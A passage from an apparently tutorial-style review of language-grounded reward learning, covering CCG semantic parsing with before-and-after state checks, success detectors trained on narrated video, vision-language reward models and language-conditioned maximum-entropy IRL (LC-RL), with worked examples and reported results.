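Williams and colleagues write these expressions in lambda calculus, a notation for functions. The function λx.chair(x) takes an object x and returns true if x is a chair. An adjective adds a second condition, so "red chair" becomes λx.red(x) ∧ chair(x), where ∧ means "and". The word "the" becomes a search for an object that meets the description, and "the biggest" becomes a search for the largest such object. Relations such as "in" and "near" take two objects and return true or false.

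To combine the meanings, the parser uses a combinatory categorial grammar, or CCG. Each entry in its lexicon (its dictionary) gives a word or phrase a meaning and a grammatical category that determines what it can combine with. A category written A/B needs a phrase of category B on its right, and the two together form a phrase of category A. With standard CCG categories, the parser could use the following entries for "Go by the red chair", one of the commands that Williams and colleagues collected:

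| Phrase | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| go by | S/NP (needs a noun phrase, gives a sentence) | λy.near(the(λx.agent(x)), y) |
| the | NP/N (needs a noun, gives a noun phrase) | λf.the(f) |
| red | N/N (needs a noun, gives a noun) | λf.λx.red(x) ∧ f(x) |
| chair | N (noun) | λx.chair(x) |

The parser first applies "red" to "chair", which gives a noun meaning λx.red(x) ∧ chair(x). Applying "the" to this noun gives a noun phrase that picks out the red chair. Finally, "go by" takes the noun phrase as its argument and completes the sentence:

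near(the(λx.agent(x)), the(λx.red(x) ∧ chair(x))).

The expression is true whenever the agent is near the red chair, so a planner can use it directly as the goal.

The program works out what "the red chair" or "the biggest room" refers to using the state at the time the person gives the command. If the command is "Take the chair to the room that the block is in" and the robot knocks the block into another room on the way, the destination is still the room where the block was at the start.

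### Checking an expression without planning

Most sentences have several possible parses, especially while the program is still learning what the words mean. The training data contain no correct expressions to compare them with. Each command instead comes with pairs of states, one from before the task and one from after it. For a candidate expression y and a pair with initial state Sᵢ and final state S_f, the check is

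V(y, S) = 1 if y is false in Sᵢ and true in S_f, and 0 otherwise.

An expression has to pass for every pair that accompanies the command. The "false before" condition excludes expressions that are true in every state, because they would give a constant reward.

Different pairs can contribute different information. In an invented example, every pair has the command "Go near the block" and ends with the robot beside the block.

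| Candidate expression | Red room to block in blue room | Red room to block in green room | Far side of green room to block in green room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent near the block | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Agent in the blue room | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Agent in the room that the block is in | Pass | Pass | Fail, already true before |

With only the first pair, all three expressions pass. The second pair rules out the blue room, just as moving the cup ruled out the rival motive in the vase example. Only the third pair, where the robot starts in the block's room, distinguishes "near the block" from "in the block's room". Before that pair is added, both expressions score the same on the check, whereas a likelihood could be higher for the one that predicts the robot's end point more exactly.

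Williams, Rhee and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem in an earlier workshop paper with the same title. When the agent in their illustration moves next to a red chair in a red room, "near the red chair" and "in the red room" are both true. They trained their parser on 400 commands for five types of task and tested it on 100 more, where it reached an F1 score of 0.79. F1 combines precision, the share of the parser's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of all commands it gets right, and ranges from 0 to 1. Many of the errors came from confusing "near" with "in", partly because people used similar words for approaching an object and entering a room.

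### Learning new words and adjusting the weights

Training starts from a handwritten seed lexicon that includes simple nouns and adjectives, comparators such as "the largest", and imperatives such as "go to", each with its category and meaning. If a phrase such as "move close to" is missing, the program tries combining its words with the kinds of entry already in the lexicon. Depending on the combination, the phrase might mean "near" or "in". The program discards entries that lead only to expressions that fail the check. Williams and colleagues adapted this procedure and its learning algorithm from Yoav Artzi and Luke Zettlemoyer's 2013 work.

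Several parses of a command may remain, so the parser scores each one. The score is a weighted sum θ · Φ(x, y), where x is the command, y is the expression, Φ lists features of the parse (such as which lexicon entries it uses) and θ holds their weights. The parser returns the expression with the highest score. To make the search manageable, it keeps only a limited number of high-scoring partial parses as it builds longer phrases.

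The weights come from a perceptron algorithm, which changes them when a wrong parse scores too well. In its simplest form, the update is

θ ← θ + Φ(x, y⁺) − Φ(x, y⁻),

where y⁺ is a parse that passes the check and y⁻ is a competing parse that fails. Features that occur only in the passing parse gain weight, and features that occur only in the failing one lose it. Over repeated passes through the data, the parser comes to prefer word meanings that keep producing valid goals.

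"Go to" was particularly difficult because it means "near" in "go to the block" and "in" in "go to the blue room". If the only relevant weights are for these two meanings, each block command shifts them toward "near" and each room command shifts them back toward "in". Williams and colleagues therefore added features that record which predicates occur together. The parser can then give a high weight to "near" with "block" and to "in" with "room", and a low weight to "in" with "block", since an agent can't get into a block.

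The fix introduced errors in nested descriptions, which the parser had previously represented correctly. Some people asked the agent to go to the room that the chair was in, instead of asking it to go near the chair. With the new features, the agent still behaved correctly on these commands, but the expressions no longer matched what the sentences meant. A check that looks only at states before and after the task can miss this kind of error, because a wrong expression can still pass.

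### How well the parser worked

The data covered 23 tasks in a three-room version of Cleanup World, including visiting rooms and moving objects. For each task, the researchers generated five before-and-after pairs in different layouts. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, saw three of the five and wrote one command that would work for all three. This was meant to make them describe the task rather than one layout.

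The workers wrote 2,211 commands. Williams and colleagues removed 174 incorrect ones by hand, which left 2,037. Many of the incorrect commands fitted only the first pair of pictures, and others were too vague to identify any task.

| Data | Pairs per training command | F1 on held-out commands |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 3 | 0.64 |
| Cleaned | 3 | 0.82 |
| Cleaned | 2 | 0.75 |
| Cleaned | 1 | 0.71 |

F1 was 0.18 higher after about 8 per cent of the commands were removed. The gain could come from better training data or a fairer test, because the cleaned version changes both the training and test commands. A parser is unlikely to find the right goal for a command that describes the wrong task, so some of the gain must come from the fairer test. The paper also reports 1,833 training and 678 test commands in the raw data, which add up to 2,511. This is exactly 300 more than the stated total, so at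 least one of these figures is probably a misprint. The cleaned figures, 1,619 and 418, add up correctly.

The last three rows use the same test commands, so they show more clearly how much varied demonstrations help. Even with one pair per command, F1 fell only to 0.71. One likely reason is that the parser shares word meanings across sentences. If one worker's "near the block" is paired with a block in the blue room and another's with a block in the green room, only the correct meaning of "near" fits both.

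The researchers computed all of these scores with the same check they used in training. They had no correct expressions for the test commands, so they counted a parse as correct if it passed on the state pairs for that command. An expression that means "in the block's room" would be marked correct for "Go near the block" unless one of the pairs exposed the difference. An F1 of 0.82 therefore measures agreement with the available examples, and the parser could be less accurate in new layouts.

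The check is useful mainly because it is fast. Williams and colleagues tested it against a method that plans for every candidate expression during training and compares each plan with a demonstrated trajectory. That method spends most of its time planning for expressions that turn out to be wrong, so they used only 50 training and 20 test commands, covering three behaviours, to finish in a reasonable time.

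| Method | Training time | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning 1 step ahead | about 20 minutes | 0.00 |
| Planning 10 steps ahead | 6.67 hours | 0.667 |
| Planning 20 steps ahead | 13.22 hours | 0.667 |
| Before-and-after check | 87 seconds | 0.72 |

The check was about 275 times faster than planning 10 steps ahead. Planning one step ahead was not enough to reach the goals, which could be 10 to 15 steps away. With 20 test commands, each command is 5 per cent of the test, so the difference between 0.667 and 0.72 means little, but the time saving is too large to be explained by the small test set.

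### The robot that moved the block

Williams and colleagues also connected the parser to a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, in a physical version of the three rooms. A motion-capture system tracked the robot and a block. In one trial they trained the parser on six sentences and six before-and-after pairs, covering "go to the green room" and "move next to the block". The robot then carried out both commands, as well as "go to the blue room", which was not in the training data.

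The seed lexicon already linked "blue", "green" and "red" to their colour predicates, so the parser didn't have to learn what "blue" meant. It learned from "green" how a colour word combines with a noun, and applied this to "blue". This is still useful, because six examples were enough to obtain a reward function for a new command. However, a single successful transfer with a known colour only demonstrates the idea and doesn't measure how often it works.

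When a user gave the robot another command, "get to the right of the block", the researchers expected it to drive around the block. Instead, the robot moved the block and ended up on the block's right.

The planner had worked correctly. The goal expression is true whenever the robot is to the right of the block, however that came about, and discounting favours reaching that state sooner. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, a goal reached on the fifth action is worth 0.81 and one reached on the ninth is worth 0.66. If pushing the block takes fewer steps than driving around it, the planner will push the block. Williams and colleagues observe that "to the right of" normally implies that the landmark stays where it is, and that neither their expressions nor their model of the rooms included this.

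More before-and-after pairs would not have solved the problem if the block stayed still in all of them. The expression "agent to the right of the block" would pass each time, because the check never covers the other states in which it is true. To rule out pushing, the researchers would need a richer expression, such as one that also requires the block to be in its original position, and some reason for the parser to prefer it. A full demonstration might provide that reason if it showed someone taking the long way around when pushing would have been quicker, but the before-and-after check discards the route.

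### What a goal cannot express

Some commands don't describe a final state. Williams and colleagues give the example "walk carefully along the river". Two walks can end in the same place even if only one followed the river carefully, so no set of final states captures the command. The researchers deliberately leave trajectories out of their semantic representation, which keeps the parser separate from the planner and makes the fast check possible. For commands like this, they suggest representing events or using temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "always". Tracking past events would make planning harder because the current state would no longer contain everything the reward depends on.

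The vocabulary is also limited to predicates the researchers wrote by hand, including four spatial relations ("in", "near", "left of" and "right of"), and the only comparison was by size. The parser can learn that "move close to" means "near", but it can't learn a meaning for "facing" if no combination of existing predicates expresses it. Using the predicates in a real house would also require a vision system that could tell whether each one was true. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) still describes hand-designed grounding and very large datasets as the usual ways of connecting language to an environment. It proposes a framework that trains agents from high-level task specifications without either, and without hand-written reward functions.

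Williams and colleagues acknowledge that IRL learns a richer class of reward functions than theirs. A weighted sum of features can represent the preferences of a person who wants to reach the chair quickly but will accept a short detour to avoid a wet floor. A goal-state reward treats every route to the chair as a success, and the discount factor alone determines how much a delay reduces the return. Later researchers trained neural networks to produce rewards from commands, so they no longer had to write each reward as a logical expression. But Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) argue that existing reward-design methods are often still too limited to capture how someone wants a long task done.

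## How can a narrated demonstration teach a robot to recognise success?

A robot with only a camera has to judge from an image whether a predicate such as "in" is true, for example whether an orange is in a bowl. In *Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations*, Tung, Harley and colleagues (2018) trained a detector to do this using videos of people describing what they were doing. The detector takes an image and a sentence and returns a reward of 1 if the sentence is true of the image and 0 if it isn't. Strictly speaking, it is a success classifier and not IRL, because its training does not fit the reward to the demonstrator's whole trajectory.

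### Using speech to cut and label the video

The teachers wore a camera and a microphone on their heads while they handled everyday objects. They named the objects and explained each action as they performed it, for example "I am placing the cup on the opening of the bottle". Google's speech recogniser turned the narration into text, and the researchers corrected its occasional mistakes by hand.

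In a silent video of someone rearranging objects on a table, it can be hard to tell where one task ends and the next begins. Tung and colleagues used the narration to find the boundaries. A new demonstration starts whenever the sentence changes, and the new sentence labels every frame until the next change. A recording of three to five minutes contains 14 to 30 short demonstrations. The teacher has to talk while working, but nobody has to watch the video afterwards and write captions. The researchers collected two hours of video and used about ten minutes, in which people picked up objects and put them down elsewhere.

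### From an image and a sentence to a reward

For "The orange is in the bowl", the detector works in four steps:

1. A syntactic parser finds the subject ("orange") and the object ("bowl") of the sentence.
2. Object detectors that cover 3,000 categories draw a box around each of the two things in the image. If either detection is too uncertain, the program discards the frame.
3. A relation module scores the arrangement. Its inputs are the position, width and height of each box, and a list of numbers (an embedding) that represents the relation in the sentence.
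4. A small neural network predicts a threshold from the same embedding. The reward is 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise.

A recurrent neural network computes the sentence's embedding and learns how much weight to give each word. After training on the videos, it gave more weight to informative words such as "left" and "right".

The object detectors had already learned their categories from large collections of labelled photographs, so the videos only had to teach the relations. The sentence also determines which parts of the scene matter. Because the relation module receives only the two boxes, it cannot learn to treat the colour of the table or the position of the teacher's hand as a sign of success. But flat boxes contain little information about depth, so an orange in a bowl and an orange behind it may both have boxes that overlap the bowl's. The module also cannot learn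 a goal that depends on appearance, such as a full cup.

The narration describes what is happening, but users usually give commands. Tung and colleagues note that "the orange in the bowl", "the orange is in the bowl" and "the orange should be in the bowl" differ in meaning but have similar embeddings in practice. A detector trained on descriptions can therefore also provide the reward for a command, as long as the two have similar embeddings.

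### Learning from the first and last frames

At the start of a demonstration the teacher's sentence is usually not yet true, and at the end it is. The training uses this difference, much as Williams and colleagues' before-and-after check did. Let S(s, k) be the relation module's score for sentence s in frame k. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, should be

L(s) = Σₖ Σₘ max(0, S(s, m) − S(s, k)),

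where k runs over the last few frames and m over the first few. A pair of frames adds to the loss only if the early frame has the higher score. Researchers call this a contrastive loss because it compares examples with each other.

The published formula reverses the two scores, giving max(0, S(s, k) − S(s, m)). If a last frame scored 2 and a first frame scored 0.5, it would produce a loss of 1.5 even though the order is correct. Minimising this loss would teach the module to score the start of the task higher than the end. The reversal is almost certainly a misprint, since both the paper's text and its diagram require the last frames to score higher.

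Even with the sign corrected, a module that gave every frame the same score would have a loss of zero, because the formula doesn't require a minimum gap between the scores. The threshold adds a stricter requirement, because its training labels are 0 for the first frames and 1 for the last, and no threshold can satisfy both if the scores are equal.

Suppose a teacher moves an orange to the left of a bowl and then puts it in the bowl. One frame serves as a positive example for the first sentence and a negative example for the second:

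| Frame | "The orange is on the left of the bowl" | "The orange is in the bowl" |
|---|---|---|
| A: before the first task | 0 | not used |
| B: between the two tasks | 1 | 0 |
| C: after the second task | not used | 1 |

Frames B and C contain the same orange, bowl and table, so the module can only tell them apart by how the objects are arranged. In machine learning, a negative example that closely resembles a positive one is called a "hard negative". Narrated video supplies hard negatives without anyone selecting them, because people tend to demonstrate related or opposite ideas one after another.

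Photographs rarely provide this contrast. If most pictures of an orange with a bowl show the orange inside it, a model can usually apply "in" correctly just by recognising the two objects. Moving the orange exposes this spurious correlation, as moving the cup did in the vase example.

### How accurate is the detector?

Tung and colleagues tested four relations on 100 simulated images each. The sentence was true of half the images, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

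| Training | In | Behind | Left | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Photographs, with random negatives | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs, then narrated videos with hard negatives | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The videos improved accuracy by more than 0.5 for "behind", "left" and "right", which is far too much to be chance with 100 images. The paper attributes this gain to only "14 demonstration videos". These were probably short demonstrations, because 14 full recordings would last at least 42 minutes and the researchers used about ten minutes of video.

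The table doesn't isolate the effect of the hard negatives, because the model with random negatives also learned from photographs instead of videos. The photographs-only model is an earlier network by Hu, Rohrbach and colleagues that locates objects by a different method, so the new object detectors may account for part of the gain. The test images were simulated. For real videos, the paper shows examples of the detector's scores but gives no accuracy figure.

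Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) test the same idea more cleanly in *RoboReward*. They trained two models to rate a robot's progress on a task from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). Most of their videos showed successes, so they made extra failures in two ways: they paired a video with an instruction that the robot hadn't carried out, and they cut videos off before the robot had finished. With neither kind of failure in the training data, the smaller model was wrong by 1.45 points on average. Changing the instructions reduced the error to 1.08, and adding the shortened videos reduced it to 0.85. Frame B in the table above combines both methods, since it shows the scene before the second task is finished and comes from a video of a different instruction.

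### Training a robot arm with the learned reward

Tung and colleagues used the detector to train a simulated robot arm to place objects inside containers. The arm started with the object in its gripper, 20 cm above the table. It made five moves, each forward, backward, left or right, and then let go. The container was about 5 cm wide and stood somewhere in a 15 by 40 cm area.

A reward of 0 or 1 gave the arm too little to learn from. Even with the simulator's true reward, training failed when attempts lasted more than two moves. Most attempts ended with a reward of 0, which doesn't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. The researchers therefore added reward shaping, which gives credit for getting closer to the goal. But measuring closeness requires a target position, which the detector can't supply because it can only evaluate images of arrangements that already exist.

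To find a target, the program places 3D models of the two objects at many positions in a simulator. It renders an image of each arrangement, scores it with the relation module and keeps the highest-scoring arrangement as the goal scene. During training, the shaping reward comes from the distance between the objects' current positions and their positions in the goal scene, and is added to the detector's 0 or 1.

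A single goal scene suits "in the bowl" better than "to the left of the bowl", which many positions satisfy equally well. Choosing the highest-scoring of many samples also favours arrangements that the relation module overrates. The paper doesn't state whether the distance reward has the potential-based form, so this reward might change which policy is best.

The researchers compared training under the learned reward with training under the true reward, for which the simulator supplied both the 0-or-1 signal and the goal positions. They also compared a policy that received the two objects' boxes with one that received the whole image. Each figure is the share of successful attempts.

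| Policy's input | Reward | Seen objects | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object boxes | True | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Object boxes | Learned | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Whole image | True | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Whole image | Learned | 0.71 | 0.40 |

The policy that took boxes as input scored 8 percentage points lower with the learned reward than with the true one on objects from training, and 28 points lower on new objects, although the detector judged 95 per cent of test images for this task correctly. The drop could have come from errors in the 0-or-1 reward, the goal scenes or both, because the learned condition replaced the two at once. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the paper gives no error margins and the image-based policy did better on unseen objects with the learned reward than with the true one, which suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs.

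The published paper by Tung and colleagues trains and tests policies in simulation, as the table shows. Waytowich, Barton and colleagues (2019) also describe it this way in *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States*. However, Fu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that Tung and colleagues "do not evaluate their reward on control problems".

However, these policy tests cover only "in", the one relation that the photographs-only model already handled well, with an accuracy of 0.89. The researchers did not train policies for "behind", "left" or "right", where the new detector was much better. They also did not train an arm with the photographs-only model for comparison. The experiment shows that a reward learned from narrated video can train a simulated arm, but it doesn't measure how much the narration helped.

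### Later success detectors

Later researchers replaced the parser, object detectors and relation module with vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on images and text together. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes a method that converts the camera image and the goal description into embeddings, compares their similarity with the image's similarity to descriptions of other situations, and applies a threshold. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) instead describes a model trained on human labels to answer a question about whether a video shows success. This model did better than task-specific detectors when the wording was unfamiliar or the visuals changed. It had more difficulty with everyday videos filmed from a person's own viewpoint, which is how Tung and colleagues' teachers recorded their demonstrations.

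Researchers have since used vision-language rewards to train physical robots. Lee and colleagues started with a policy that moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 5 per cent of attempts and opened a drawer in 10 per cent. Reinforcement learning with their model's ratings raised these success rates to 50 and 80 per cent, respectively. With rewards from a person, they reached 75 and 90 per cent. Each figure comes from 20 attempts. In their simulations, a learned 0-or-1 reward worked significantly worse than a learned progress score, which is another reason to give partial credit.

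Recognising success in unfamiliar settings remains difficult. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a detector that takes ten frames from a robot's main camera and the final frame from any other cameras. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 95.2 per cent on a type of robot from its training data and 78.2 per cent in unfamiliar robot and laboratory settings. The original model, before robot-specific training, reached 79.4 per cent in those unfamiliar settings. Chen did not test the detector as a reward for training policies.

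The number of frames matters too. In the unfamiliar settings, Chen's detector scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89 per cent of the time, but only 78 per cent when given just the final frame. Tung and colleagues' detector scores one frame at a time, so it cannot use evidence of how the objects reached their positions.

Recent models are also sensitive to wording. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, gave models the same robot video with several instructions that meant the same thing. GPT-5.1 rated the same video a failure under one wording and a success under another in 15 per cent of cases when the rewording only replaced words with synonyms, and in 30 per cent when it turned an action into a description of the goal, or the reverse. The corresponding figures for the smaller RoboReward model were 3 and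 9 per cent. Jeung and colleagues did not test Tung and colleagues' detector, but their results suggest that it is worth testing whether "is in the bowl" and "should be in the bowl" have similar embeddings, and that training on robot videos with progress scores makes a model less sensitive to the difference.

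## How can one reward function be learned for many commands?

A language-conditioned reward takes the sentence as an input, so one network can learn from many commands at once and then score behaviour under a new command. Fu and colleagues trained such a network with maximum-entropy IRL and called the method language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL). LC-RL fits the reward to the demonstrator's whole route, whereas Tung and colleagues' detector learned from the first and last frames of each task. LC-RL also needs no handwritten predicates, because the network computes the reward from what the agent sees. Hwang and colleagues still used LC-RL as their baseline in 2025.

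### Why learn a reward and not a policy?

The obvious alternative is a language-conditioned policy, a network that takes the current view and the command and returns an action. The simplest way to train one is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to train the network to copy the demonstrator's actions.

For the command "go to the fruit bowl", a suitable reward could be little more than a detector that outputs a high number when the bowl is in view and a low one otherwise. If the detector works in one house, it should work in another. A policy for the same command has to turn left in one hallway and walk straight in the next, usually while the bowl is out of sight. It must interpret the command and plan a route at the same time, and it fails if either skill does not carry over to the new house. With a learned reward, the network only has to interpret the command, and a planner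 or reinforcement learning algorithm can find the route once the agent is in the house.

The disadvantage of learning only a reward function is that the agent must plan or practise in a building before it can act there, whereas a cloned policy can act immediately. Fu and colleagues accept that a policy may be the better choice when lack of time or safety concerns rule out practice.

### One objective for many tasks

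Each task is a separate MDP with a house, a goal, a command ℓ and a set of demonstrations. The houses have different layouts, so a state such as "square 12, facing north" could be in a kitchen in one house and a bathroom in another, and a reward that depended on the state could not transfer between them. Fu and colleagues therefore make the reward depend on the observation o(s), which is what the agent sees from state s and has the same format in every house.

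Within one task, the model of the demonstrator is the usual one:

p(τ | ℓ, θ) = exp(r(τ, ℓ; θ)) / Z.

Here τ is a trajectory, θ stands for all the weights of the network, r(τ, ℓ; θ) is the trajectory's total discounted reward under the command, and Z is the normalising sum, as before. Training looks for the weights that maximise

E over tasks [ E over demonstrations [ log p(τ | ℓ, θ) ] ],

where E means an average. The weights are the same for every task, and only the house and the command change. The result is a single set of weights, with no posterior over the rewards that would have fitted equally well.

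To improve the weights, the program needs the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change raises the objective fastest. The logarithm of the probability is r(τ, ℓ; θ) − log Z. The gradient of the first term is the gradient of the demonstrated trajectory's reward. The gradient of log Z works out as the average gradient of the reward over all trajectories, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. Grouping both terms by state and action gives

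gradient = Σ [ρ_demo(s, a) − ρ_model(s, a)] × ∇r(o(s), a, ℓ; θ),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The first ρ measures how often the demonstrator took action a in state s, and the second how often the model expects it under the current reward. The symbol ∇r is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. (Fu and colleagues use the causal version of maximum-entropy IRL that Gleave and Toyer describe, and the gradient has this form there too.)

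Suppose the command is "go to the fruit bowl" and the demonstrator spends six steps beside the bowl and one beside the fridge. Under the current reward, the expected counts are two and five. The differences are +4 and −4, so the update raises the reward for the view of the bowl and lowers it for the view of the fridge. The same weights compute the reward in every house, so the update also affects similar views elsewhere and other commands that contain "fruit bowl". If the demonstrated and expected visits match everywhere, the gradient is zero and learning stops.

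When the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇r is the list of features, and the formula becomes the difference in feature totals that Ziebart and colleagues used. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) applied the same idea to neural networks in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They use the difference in visits to each state as an error signal and pass it back through the network by backpropagation, the standard method for computing how each weight contributed to an output. Fu and colleagues added the command as an input and trained across many houses.

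### Planning inside the training loop

The demonstrated visits come straight from the recordings. The expected visits are harder, because they change every time the reward changes. Each round of training therefore contains a complete planning problem:

1. The program picks a task at random, with its command and demonstrations.
2. The network computes a reward for every state and action in that house under that command.
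3. The program plans backwards to find the best behaviour under this reward.
4. It then follows that behaviour forwards from the start to find how often the agent would visit each state and take each action.
5. It subtracts these visits from the demonstrated ones and updates the weights with the gradient.

Wulfmeier and colleagues write out the two planning steps. Without a discount factor, the backward step repeats

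Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

until the values stop changing. The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. Q(s, a) scores an action by its immediate reward plus the value of what follows, and V(s) summarises the scores of all the actions in a state. The probability of each action is then exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), so better actions are more likely but none is impossible. The forward step starts with the agent in its initial state. At every time step, it moves the probability of being in each state on to the next states, according to these action probabilities and the transition probabilities T.

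Both steps use T, so training requires complete knowledge of how actions change the state. Fu and colleagues accepted this restriction to avoid running a trial-and-error learner inside every update, which would be slow and could fail for reasons unrelated to language. They divided each simulated house into a grid small enough to solve exactly, but computing the reward for every state was still the main bottleneck. Moving a cup from the kitchen to the bathroom creates new states throughout the house but doesn't change the view of the living room. Storing the rewards for recurring views made this computation 10 to 100 times faster.

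Once trained, the reward function takes only an observation, an action and a command as inputs, so it does not need T. An agent has these inputs even in an unmapped house. Fu and colleagues compare this to training a robot in a laboratory and then using the learned reward elsewhere.

### How the command affects the reward

The network uses an LSTM, which reads words in order and keeps a running summary, to turn the command into a list of 32 numbers. To turn the agent's surroundings into another list of 32, it processes four small images, one in each compass direction, with the same convolutional network and adds the results. It then multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and a final layer turns the products into a single reward.

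Multiplication lets the command determine which parts of the scene affect the reward. Suppose the seventh entry of the image list is large whenever a fruit bowl is in view. If the seventh entry for "go to the fruit bowl" is also large, their product can raise the reward. If that entry is near zero for "go to the laptop", the bowl has almost no effect under that command. In real networks, single entries rarely correspond so neatly to single objects. Multiplication was also not essential, since joining the two lists end to end gave a success rate of 65.8 per cent on the training tasks, compared with 67.3 per cent for multiplying them.

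The choice to end the image network with max pooling mattered more. Max pooling keeps the strongest response to each feature anywhere in the image, so a bowl on the left counts as much as a bowl on the right. When Fu and colleagues replaced it with a fully connected layer, which treats each position separately, success fell to 53.1 per cent on the training tasks and from 49.7 to 38.4 per cent on new ones.

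The images were easier to interpret than a camera's because the simulator labelled every pixel with one of 61 classes. The network had to learn which label the words referred to and what arrangement of labels meant success, but it didn't have to recognise a fruit bowl from its colour and shape.

### Success in new houses

Fu and colleagues built 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts from SUNCG, a collection of simulated 3D homes. About half were navigation tasks ("go to X") and the rest were pick-and-place tasks ("move X to Y"). The researchers generated all the commands with a simple grammar. They deliberately left out directions such as "turn left, walk down the hallway" because an agent could follow these without planning. An agent could step forward, turn left, turn right, or pick up and put down an object, and it had 30 steps to finish.

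The training set had 1,004 tasks, each with 10 demonstrations sampled from the optimal policy. Another 236 tasks tested new combinations of objects and places in the same houses, and 173 took place in houses not in the training set.

The researchers compared LC-RL with three other methods. The cloned policy used almost the same network as the reward function and learned from the exact optimal action probabilities. GAIL-Exact is a version of generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a discriminator network to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's and rewards the agent for behaviour that resembles the demonstrator's. Reward regression trained the reward network directly on the true rewards, which would not be available in practice, to estimate the best result the network could achieve. For all three reward-based methods, an exact planner then found the best behaviour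 under the learned reward. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| GAIL-Exact | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| LC-RL | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Regression on true rewards | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

In new houses, LC-RL succeeded about four times as often as the cloned policy, which completed none of the pick-and-place tasks there. The cloned policy did badly even on its training tasks. Fu and colleagues suspect that learning one policy for many houses is much harder when the command names only the goal, because the policy must then learn how each house's layout relates to the command.

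However, the comparison favours the reward-based methods. Their planner knew the full layout of the new house and could evaluate the reward from every position before the agent moved, whereas the cloned policy had only the agent's current view. Some of the gap between 36.4 and 8.5 per cent must come from having a map. The result is most relevant to a robot that can map a building before it takes commands, which Fu and colleagues consider realistic for indoor navigation.

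Even when trained by regression on the true rewards, the network failed on 34 per cent of tasks in new houses, so better inference from demonstrations could not have fixed all the errors. Inferring the reward from demonstrations instead raised the failure rate by 29 percentage points.

One common error was to reward the agent for bringing the object to the right place without requiring it to put the object down. Arriving and putting the object down are hard to separate because they nearly always occur together in the demonstrations. The formula allows the reward to depend on the action, but the published diagram of the network shows only the images and the command as inputs. If the diagram is complete, the network had only the images to show whether the agent was still holding the object. Fu and colleagues say that this error made success much lower on pick-and-place tasks than on navigation.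 Their figures only partly support this. LC-RL did worse on pick-and-place in the training tasks and in new houses, but better on new tasks in familiar houses (56.7 against 47.8 per cent).

### When the agent has to learn by trial and error

Fu and colleagues also tested the case that motivated their design, in which the agent has a learned reward but no map. They replaced the exact planner with DQN, so the agent had to practise each task. DQN is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action from experience.

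| Reward and learner | Shaping | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-RL, exact planner | none | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| LC-RL, DQN | none | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| LC-RL, DQN | yes | 12.9 | 14.1 | 14.9 |
| True-reward regression, DQN | none | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| True-reward regression, DQN | yes | 54.7 | 58.9 | 57.5 |

Without shaping, LC-RL succeeded no more often in new houses than the cloned policy, which succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time, even though the LC-RL agent had practised there. Its success rate was just as low on training tasks, so the main problem was finding good behaviour under the reward, not transferring the reward to a new house.

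Exploration is the first of two difficulties that contribute to this failure. DQN mostly repeats the action that currently looks best and occasionally tries a random one. If only one sequence of 20 actions reached the goal, an agent choosing at random among four actions would find it about once in a trillion attempts. Most goals can be reached in several ways, but the chance is still tiny. This difficulty explains why the regression reward did equally badly without shaping.

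The shaping term removes most of this difficulty. It is potential-based, and its potential is the optimal value function, the highest total reward the agent can still expect from each state. When that value function is computed for the same reward, the shaped reward is zero for a best action and negative for any other, so the agent gets useful feedback at every step. With shaping, the regression reward's success rate in new houses rose from 9.2 to 57.5 per cent. Computing the value function requires a map, so Fu and colleagues included shaping as a diagnostic rather than a proposed solution.

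LC-RL gained much less from shaping, which suggests that the second difficulty is noise in the learned reward. IRL compares the demonstrations with the behaviour that an exact planner finds. When the goal has a large reward, small errors elsewhere barely change the best route, so the gradient does little to remove them. However, those errors are the only reward signal available to a learner that has not yet reached the goal.

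Suppose the network gives a reward of 10 at the goal and, by mistake, 0.05 for every step spent beside a window. With Fu and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal on the twentieth step is worth about 8.3, and spending all 30 steps at the window is worth about 1.3. An exact planner therefore goes to the goal. DQN may never have reached the goal during training, and if so, the window is the best source of reward it has found, and further training makes it more likely to stay there.

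Better exploration methods would probably help, as Fu and colleagues expect, but the shaping results suggest that the reward itself also needs to be smoother. A reward can be accurate enough for a planner but still hard for an agent to learn from by trial and error.

### Training the reward against the agent

Adversarial methods train without an exact planner. The agent learns by trial and error while the reward network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from successful examples. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) developed one such method, AGILE, in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, at about the same time as LC-RL.

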